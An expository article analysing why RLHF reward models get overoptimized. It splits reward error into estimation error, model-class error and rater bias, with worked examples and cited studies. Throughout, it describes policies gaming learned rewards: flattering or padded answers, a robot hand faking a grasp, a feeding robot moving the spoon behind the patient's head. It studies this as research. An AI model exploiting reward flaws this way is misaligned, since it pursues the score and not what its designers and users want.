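# Estimation error and systematic misspecification in learned reward models: which of them causes overoptimization

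## How reward models are learned and overoptimized

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that turning a raw text predictor into an assistant still typically involves a learned score of this kind, explicit or implicit.

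Designers want answers that are good by some standard, called the true reward (written r*), which nobody observes directly. Training instead maximizes a proxy reward supplied by the reward model. With enough training, the proxy reward can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called overoptimization. The errors behind it might come from having too few comparisons, or they might be errors that no number of comparisons would correct. The two kinds of error call for different remedies.

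### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The InstructGPT pipeline has three steps. First, about 40 contractors write example answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on these. Next, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to each prompt, the contractors rank them, and a reward model learns from the rankings. Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores that the reward model gives its answers.

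Each ranking task covered between 4 and 9 answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one task yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are strongly correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent judgements. Ouyang and colleagues also state that the model learns the judgements of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

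To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other.

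The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the loss

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one that the rater rejected. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the total; if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the pair adds 2.13. Minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation: it finds the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Suppose 73 raters in 100 pick y₁ over y₂. For that pair alone, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by log(73/27), or about 1. The fit reproduces the frequency of the choice, and the raters' reasons for choosing never enter into it.

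Comparisons give information only about differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Scores for answers to different prompts do not show which answer is better, so a poem that scores 3.1 is not necessarily a better answer than tax advice that scores 2.4. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

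Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks all answers correctly, and selecting by it cannot systematically lower quality. The errors that matter are those in the reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues follow common practice in assuming that a hidden reward generates the raters' choices and that this same reward is the goal of training. This makes the mathematics much simpler, but it treats what raters choose as what designers want. If the two differ, a reward model that fits the choices perfectly will still not match what designers want.

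### Two ways of optimizing against the score

In this literature a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt; a language model is one. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimization, typically the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π produces. It is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

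The problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large β leaves the reference policy almost untouched, while a small β concentrates nearly everything on the top-scoring answers. A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels against Z(x), so here too only differences count. Actual training runs approximate this solution without reaching it exactly.

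Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, obtaining r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. This method, called direct preference optimization, has the same problem, because the policy's implicit reward is still learned from the same raters' comparisons.

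Best-of-N selection is simpler and changes no weights. The reference policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer is selected, whereas the tilt depends on how large the differences between scores are.

Its distance from the reference policy has a well-known formula,

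KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence can be derived by ordering all possible answers by score and letting u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below the selected answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, which is log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the KL is log N − (N − 1)/N. Four samples give a KL of 0.64, sixteen give 1.84, and a thousand give only 5.9.

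Stiennon and colleagues state the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where the same answer almost never appears twice among N samples.

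KL is a convenient measure of how much a given method has optimized the policy, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without affecting quality, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

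### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the regime in which more optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Light optimization typically raises the proxy reward and improves the answers, because the reward model has learned something true about quality. Then the gains in quality shrink, and past some point quality stops rising and often declines. The proxy reward still climbs, so the training run looks healthy to anyone who watches only that number. Gao and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

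A small example reproduces the whole pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Call them the careful, the vague and the flattering answer. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose that only the flattering answer earns the spurious score, at a value of 1. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The proxy is right that the careful answer beats the vague one, which settles almost every comparison the reference policy would generate, and wrong about the flattering answer, which hardly ever appears. Applying the tilt with smaller and smaller β gives:

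| Policy | Careful | Vague | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At first the tilt mainly moves probability from the vague answer to the careful one, so quality rises. The flattering answer also gains probability, but it starts with very little. Once the vague answer has little probability left, further gains in proxy reward come from replacing careful answers with flattering ones, and quality eventually falls well below where it started. Best-of-N follows the same pattern here, with average quality falling from 0.84 with 4 samples to 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100.

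*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other ways an imperfect proxy can behave, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours. The overall size of the errors can be a bad guide to this, since even the proxy in the example is right about the pair that makes up nearly all the traffic.

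Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, a distinction Lambert draws in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets high scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer track what people want. This distinction holds for the policy, but the reward model may itself have overfitted a small set of comparisons, in which case ordinary overfitting at that earlier stage made the target wrong.

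### Coverage

The flattering answer was a problem partly because it was rare. If the comparison data come from the reference policy, raters hardly ever see such an answer, so the reward model's score for it is based on little evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a distribution shift in which optimization queries the reward model in regions where the comparisons constrain it poorly.

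Coverage measures this. If μ(y|x) is the probability that an answer appears in the comparison data, the density ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is how many times more often the policy produces the answer than the data contain it. One summary of the ratio is its maximum over all answers, which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses for learning from fixed datasets in general. Another is its average over the answers that the policy produces, which Huang, Li and colleagues use in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025). Both equal 1 when the policy matches the data and grow as coverage gets worse.

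If the data in the three-answer example come from the reference policy, coverage is decent at β = 0.1, where the largest ratio is 4.3 (for the flattering answer, 8.7% against 2%) and the average is 1.7. At β = 0.02, the largest ratio is 43 and the average is 37, because the policy mostly produces the flattering answer, which was only one in fifty of the answers the raters saw.

When the data come from the reference policy, KL is the average logarithm of this same ratio, so a KL penalty helps protect coverage. The protection is loose because the average can be modest even when the ratio is large for a few answers. Developers can also improve coverage by collecting new comparisons of the optimized policy's own answers. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and Ouyang and colleagues took some of their comparisons from policies already trained by reinforcement learning.

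Coverage limits how precisely the data can determine a score, but has no bearing on whether the raters are right. Suppose we have 1,000 comparisons between answers drawn from the reference policy, and about 20 of them are between the flattering answer and the careful one. If raters choose according to the true qualities, 0.4 for the flattering answer and 0.9 for the careful one, they pick the flattering answer 38% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The flattering answer will still win at least half of those 20 comparisons by chance in about 18% of such datasets, and a reward model trained on one of these datasets may well rank the flattering answer first. With 100,000 comparisons, about 2,000 would be between these two answers, and the flattering answer would practically never win half of them by chance.

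Suppose instead that the raters enjoy being flattered and really pick that answer 52% of the time, as proxy rewards of 0.64 and 0.54 imply. The reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons could look the same, and the policy would go wrong in the same way. But training on 100,000 comparisons would only measure the raters' mistake more precisely.

Early work raised both concerns. Stiennon and colleagues attributed the imperfection of their reward model to its limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons, which covered a narrow range of summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that fitting the raters' judgements well does not show that those judgements capture what matters. Lambert lists several kinds of error that might cause overoptimization and calls it an open research question which of them do. One way to make the question precise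 is to ask whether overoptimization would go away if the same raters supplied unlimited comparisons.

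## Which errors more data would remove

If the same raters kept comparing answers indefinitely, the reward model's scores would converge to fixed values. More comparisons of the same kind could not correct any error that remained. Isolating that error requires two more reward functions between the learned reward r̂ₙ (fitted to n comparisons) and the true reward r*.

The rater reward, r_lab, is the function that best summarises how often raters choose one answer over another. It has the lowest average loss on unlimited comparisons when nothing restricts its form. The population-limit reward, r_inf, has the lowest average loss on the same comparisons among the functions that a given class of reward models can express. Adding and subtracting these two gives an exact identity:

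r̂ₙ − r* = (r̂ₙ − r_inf) + (r_inf − r_lab) + (r_lab − r*).

| Term | Name | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| r̂ₙ − r_inf | Estimation error | More comparisons of the same kind |
| r_inf − r_lab | Model-class error | A reward model that can express more |
| r_lab − r* | Rater bias | Different raters, instructions or working conditions |

Model-class error and rater bias together make up systematic misspecification. Only score differences within a prompt matter, so the identity applies to the learned gap between two answers minus the true gap. Its terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. The identity also assumes that the comparisons determine r_inf, which they don't do for answers that never appear in them.

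### A majority for the wrong answer

Take a correct answer A and a flattering answer B to the same prompt. Raters choose B 60% of the time. If the reward model can give the two answers any scores it likes, and d is the score of B minus the score of A, the average loss on unlimited comparisons is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of the expected loss is σ(d) − 0.6, where d is B's reward minus A's. It is zero when d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so the population-limit reward favours B by 0.405, whatever the sample size. If the true reward favours A by 1, rater bias is 1.405 in B's favour and model-class error is zero.

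Only the estimation error depends on n. It is typically about 0.2 with 100 comparisons of this pair, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. A confidence interval computed from the comparisons would also narrow around 0.405, so it would exclude the true value more firmly as n grew.

Small samples can even give a smaller total error than large ones here. A wins the majority by luck about 17% of the time with 10 comparisons, but less than 2% of the time with 100. If A wins 6 of 10, the learned reward favours A by 0.405. Measured as A minus B, the estimation error is then +0.81 and the rater bias is −1.405, for a total error of −0.595. More comparisons would remove the estimation error and leave a total error of −1.405.

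### What stays fixed as the data grow

The meaning of "more data" depends on what stays fixed as n increases. The definitions above fix the raters, their instructions and working conditions, the distribution of answers they compare, and the class of reward models. Changing any of these changes how much of the error belongs to each term.

Instructions are the simplest case. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human judgements vary with factors including instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design. Suppose the developers tell raters to check both answers against a source, and raters now choose A 70% of the time. The rater reward is then 0.847 higher for A than for B, and rater bias falls from 1.405 to 0.153. But if the developers have only 100 comparisons made under the new instructions, the typical estimation error rises from 0.02 to about 0.2. Pooling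 these with 10,000 old comparisons would not help much, because a reward fitted to the combined data would still be 0.39 higher for B.

More data can mean more comparisons from the same raters or comparisons from additional raters. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors. If those contractors like bullet points more than most people do, a million further comparisons from them would preserve that taste, and the error would count as rater bias. If more data instead means recruiting more contractors from the same labour market, the quirks of the original 40 would average out, and the same error would count as estimation error. Both conventions are coherent, so anyone who claims that more data would or would not help needs to state which one they are using.

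The distribution of answers matters most when the model class is narrow. A crude reward model, for example, might only be able to multiply an answer's length by a number w. Short, medium and long answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and the raters' rewards for them are 0, 1 and 0. If the data contain only short and medium answers, w = 1 fits them perfectly, but the model then scores long answers 1 point above medium ones when raters put them 1 point below, a model-class error of 2. If the developers add an equal number of comparisons between medium and long answers, w falls to 0 even though the raters' rewards haven't changed, and the model is off by 1 on both kinds of pair. A model that could score each length separately would have no model-class error, but it would have to learn each gap from half of the comparisons, so its estimation error would be larger.

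The rater reward itself can depend on which pairs appear in the data. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are equal. If nobody compares C with A, the best-fitting scores put A above C by 0.81, although raters would pick C. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar definition of the best fit for choices that violate the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the scores whose differences are closest to the raters' log-odds.

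Mathematical results on estimation error depend on the same conventions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first bounds this error for n independent comparisons from one fixed distribution. A policy whose answers have drifted from that distribution requires a further result, with reweighted comparisons.

### Earlier divisions of the error

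Statisticians have long split the error of a learned predictor in a similar way. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate an approximation error, which arises because the best predictor may lie outside the chosen family of functions, from an estimation error, which arises from having finitely many examples. A larger family typically lowers the former and raises the latter. They add an optimization error for training that stops before it has fully minimized the loss. (In the identity above that shortfall falls within r̂ₙ − r_inf, although longer training would remove it and more comparisons need not.)

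The scheme measures error against the function that best predicts the labels, so it doesn't account for errors in the labels themselves. For many uses it doesn't need to, such as forecasting what raters will choose, whether or not they choose well.

Schulman's invited talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023) applied this vocabulary to RLHF. In the abstract, he describes the method as a series of approximations and warns that any of them can take the result further from what designers want. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Schulman's sources of error are approximation (the reward model cannot perfectly fit the preferences), estimation (it overfits its training set) and optimization (the policy trains too hard against it). The first two closely match model-class error and estimation error. The third describes how much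 damage other errors do rather than an error in the reward itself, because training hard against a correct reward would do no harm.

Schulman's three-part list omits rater bias. A reward model could fit the preferences perfectly, without overfitting, and still favour B by 0.405. The omission doesn't show that Schulman overlooked the problem, since the list is available only second-hand and Lambert ends one version of it with "etc." *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, an account of the talk in the Interconnects newsletter, describes RLHF as resting on the belief that rewards measured from labellers in a controlled setting mirror what users want. Rater bias can make that belief false.

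In discussing the limits of their experiments, Gao and colleagues describe a further source of overoptimization, the "mismatch between the ground truth labels and the actual human intent". Their mundane example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments exclude this source by design. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaces the human raters and also defines the truth. Its labels always mark the answer that it scores higher, so they never rank two answers wrongly. Any overoptimization in this set-up must come from too few comparisons, from smaller reward models that cannot reproduce the large one, or from answers unlike those in the data. The experiments therefore cannot measure how much overoptimization rater bias would add.

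An older line of work had the opposite blind spot. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Since they learned no reward from comparisons, there was no estimation error, and every fault was systematic. They sorted the faults into three types:

- Misweighting: the proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, as when a traffic controller penalizes hard acceleration too lightly.
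- Ontological misspecification: the proxy captures the goal through the wrong quantity, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- Scope misspecification: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as speeds on highways but not on local streets.

Raters can make each of these errors. They may give fluency too much weight, judge whether an answer sounds correct instead of whether it is, or consider only the text and not what happens when someone follows the advice. In the experiments, training on the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases: one of four misweightings, three of four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine hand-picked proxies can't establish how often such errors cause overoptimization, but they show that a systematically wrong reward doesn't always cause it. In the traffic simulation, for instance, penalizing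 acceleration too lightly did no harm, but when speed replaced commuting time in the reward, the larger models stopped cars from merging onto the highway at all.

### Random label noise

Raters misclick, misread and lose patience. If the resulting label errors are random and the noise model is correct, they count as estimation error rather than rater bias, because they average out with more data.

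Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2, so that an attentive rater picks the better one 88% of the time, but 10% of clicks land on the wrong button. The recorded choices then favour the better answer 80.5% of the time. Someone who knows the slip rate can correct for it: (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 gives back 88%, and with enough comparisons the learned gap approaches 2. The slips only make each comparison less informative, so it takes more comparisons to estimate the gap.

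A standard Bradley–Terry fit that ignores the slips converges to a gap of 1.42. The 0.58 shortfall is a systematic error, and it falls under rater bias because the rater reward summarises the recorded choices, including the slips. The error is fairly mild because the better answer still scores higher, so best-of-N selection between the two would be unaffected.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result about noise in how raters perceive an answer's value. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank the answers by their average value.

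The condition that the noise be the same for every answer matters a great deal. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each alternative a number a between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 were worth exactly a. Those at 0.8 or above were worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, so their average value was still a. Alternatives at 0.9 and 0.4 then each beat a randomly drawn rival half of the time. A standard fit scores them alike, although the first is worth more than twice as much on average. No amount of data corrects this ranking, even though the noise averages zero for every alternative.

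Real label noise may well be uneven. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research showing that variation in labels often has structure, and raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session distort labels in ways that survive into the reward model. Suppose attentive raters pick a short correct answer over a long padded one 80% of the time, while raters too tired to keep reading pick the long one 90% of the time. If half of the comparisons come from tired raters, the pooled choices favour the long answer by 55 to 45. Tiredness then produces the same kind of error as a preference for flattery, even though it looks like noise to whoever runs the labelling.

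### Honest raters with different aims

In the other hard case, raters know what they want and report it accurately, but they want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the usual pipeline assumes that aggregating raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. In this case, it is unclear what the true signal would be.

Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. This is equivalent to the voting rule of the same name. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function free to take any form, with a small penalty on large scores. Real comparisons don't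 come from uniformly random pairs, so in practice the ranking should resemble a Borda count that weights some rivals more heavily than others.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of raters come from high-income families and lose 1 unit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants then benefits raters by 1.2 units on average. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving them out, so the learned reward for leaving them out converges to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above the reward for mentioning them.

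If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and silence would be the better policy. The comparisons would be the same, because each rater reports only which answer is better, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons, however many, can always rank the answers correctly by average value.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the choice of r*. If designers want the greatest average benefit, the gap between the fitted reward and that goal is rater bias, even though no rater is biased in the everyday sense. If they want whatever most raters prefer, the Pell Grant result is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat average benefit as obviously right, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Designers therefore have to choose r* before they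 can decide which term of the identity the disagreement belongs to. They could also give the reward model the missing context, such as the student's income. The rater reward would then be a different function, with separate scores for rich and poor students, and much of the disagreement would disappear.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include the criterion. They collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model give harmful answers), one safe and one harmful, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both. These results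 fit the theory, but the experiment did not vary the number of comparisons, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 25.1% would remain with unlimited data.

They then trained reward models that output a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. The range represents disagreement from hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it may not narrow to a single score even with infinitely many comparisons. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced one such model's rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

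## Errors on responses unlike anything in the preference data

Errors on answers that raters never saw are harder to classify than those in the earlier examples, where raters had seen the answers, if only a few times. Suppose reinforcement learning leads a policy to pad its answers to ten times their usual length. The reward model gives the padded answers very high scores, although no comparison included one and any rater would have marked them down.

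### Two classifications of the same error

One can argue that this is estimation error:

1. Raters would have rejected the padded answer if anyone had shown it to them.
2. The reward model is able to express the right score.
3. Enough comparisons that included padded answers would therefore have corrected the score.
4. An error that more comparisons would correct is estimation error.

One can also argue that it is misspecification:

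1. "More comparisons" means more from the distribution that produced the existing ones.
2. That distribution never produces padded answers.
3. The error therefore survives unlimited comparisons.
4. An error that survives unlimited comparisons is misspecification.

Both arguments are valid and make the same assumptions about the raters and the network. They differ only in whether the distribution of answers may widen as n grows. The identity has no term for errors on answers that the comparisons never contain. The definitions above hold the distribution fixed, which seems to favour calling these errors misspecification, but misspecification is measured from r_inf, which the comparisons do not determine for those answers.

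The distribution might still produce padded answers, though very rarely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that standard language models give every possible answer some positive probability, so truly unlimited comparisons would include padded answers too. The definition then still holds, but this doesn't help in practice. If one answer in a billion is padded, 100,000 comparisons have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing at least one. Some sampling methods also rule answers out completely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) generated answers by choosing each word fragment from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability, so any answer that needed a less likely fragment could not occur. They lifted this restriction during reinforcement learning.

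### Why the data leave some scores open

A score is unidentified if more than one value for it would fit even unlimited data of the available kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including comparisons. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as an unknown constant added to all scores for a prompt. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if raters observe everything relevant and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their choice probabilities completely determine the best policy. This result assumes that the choice probabilities are known for all pairs, but a real dataset covers only some pairs.

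In a toy example, each answer has a quality q and a length ℓ, and raters choose by quality alone, so the true reward is r* = q. In the comparison data, better answers are always longer, and after rescaling, ℓ = q for every answer. The reward model computes a·q + b·ℓ. On the data this equals (a + b)·q, so all weights with a + b = 1 fit equally well, and the comparisons cannot determine b. There is no rater bias, and there is no model-class error, since a = 1 and b = 0 gives the true reward.

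The value of b then depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favour some functions over others that fit equally well. Suppose the network represents quality with a signal s times as strong as its signal for length, and gradient descent starts from zero weights. Every comparison pushes the two weights in the same proportion, and training ends with a = s²/(1 + s²) and b = 1/(1 + s²). The scores for four answers are then:

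| Answer | Quality (true reward) | Length | Score, s = 3 | Score, s = 1 | Score, s = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thorough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concise | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

The three reward models have the same loss on the training data and on any held-out comparisons from the same source. Yet best-of-N selection among these four answers picks the thorough one when s = 3 and the padded one in the other two cases. A small s seems more likely than a large one, because length is easier to detect in a text than quality. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues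 trained sets of 25 language reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but diverged on other answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

An answer can be new and still have an identified score. If the data contain qualities only up to 3, an answer with quality 5 and length 5 is new, but all three models score it correctly. A score is unidentified when functions in the model class that fit the data disagree about it, so identification depends on the model class as well as the data. With a more flexible class that could give any score to any combination of length and quality, this answer's score would be unidentified too.

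A hundred comparisons between the padded and the brief answer would nearly determine b, while a million more of the old kind would leave it unchanged. Raters would split about evenly between the two answers, so the gap in scores, 9b, would be near 0. The standard error of b would be about 0.02.

Reweighting the old comparisons would not help, because ℓ = q holds under any weighting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* uses reweighting for the narrow-class problem described earlier, in which the best fit changes with the distribution of answers. The method gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy would produce more often. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of summaries that a gold reward model scored above the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, without new labels. Some of that gain probably did not come from the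 corrected reward. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, keeping the old reward model and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

### When low training error permits high regret

Because all three models in the table have the same loss, no test on held-out data of the same kind can distinguish them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy.

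A reward model can have low average error on its training data and still rank a bad answer first. Suppose that, for a single prompt, a bad answer has a true reward 5 lower than the best answer's and makes up one in a million of the answers in the data. If the model overrates only this answer, by slightly more than 5, it ranks the answer first, but the average error over the data rises by only about 0.000005. In general, if an answer has probability p in the data and a true reward Δ below the best, overrating it enough to rank it first adds about pΔ to the average error. A regret of Δ is therefore possible whenever the tolerated average error exceeds pΔ.

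If every answer has probability at least p, an average error of ε limits the error on any single answer to ε/p, and picking the top-scoring answer loses at most 2ε/p. A low enough training error therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the worst-covered answer that optimization can reach. A KL penalty relaxes this requirement only a little. With β = 0.1, an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million needs a score about 1.4 higher (0.1 times the natural logarithm of a million) to become as likely as an answer that the policy gives almost every time.

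### If raters would also be wrong

The error on the padded answer is easy to repair because raters would judge the answer correctly. Suppose instead that they prefer it to the brief answer 70% of the time, perhaps because padding looks like effort. Without comparisons between the two, the reward model with s = 1/3 scores the padded answer 8.1 above the brief one, although they are equally good. Unlimited comparisons would reduce the gap only to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Of the original error, 7.25 came from missing comparisons and 0.85 from the raters.

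Nobody can determine from the original data how much of this error is estimation error and how much is misspecification, because that depends on judgements raters have not yet made. The result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* also requires that raters observe everything their preferences depend on. Raters can see that an answer is padded, but they won't know that a citation is fabricated unless they look it up, so showing them more answers with fabricated citations might only confirm the error.

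### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the pattern of the toy example in simulated robots. A program compared recorded movements according to the true reward and made no mistakes, which rules out rater bias. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons and did well on held-out ones. Policies trained on the learned rewards mostly failed, while policies trained on the true reward usually succeeded:

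| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth, but past that point the distance grows while the signed difference keeps falling, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the data contained a slight correlation between arm speed and reward, and the robot learned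 to spin.

Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as the arm's speed, greatly improved the reaching policy. In the toy example, this would correspond to hiding length from the reward model. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the true reward depended on the misleading input. The effect of network size also fits the role of inductive bias. In one comparison, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that policies reached in training (0.707 against 0.598).

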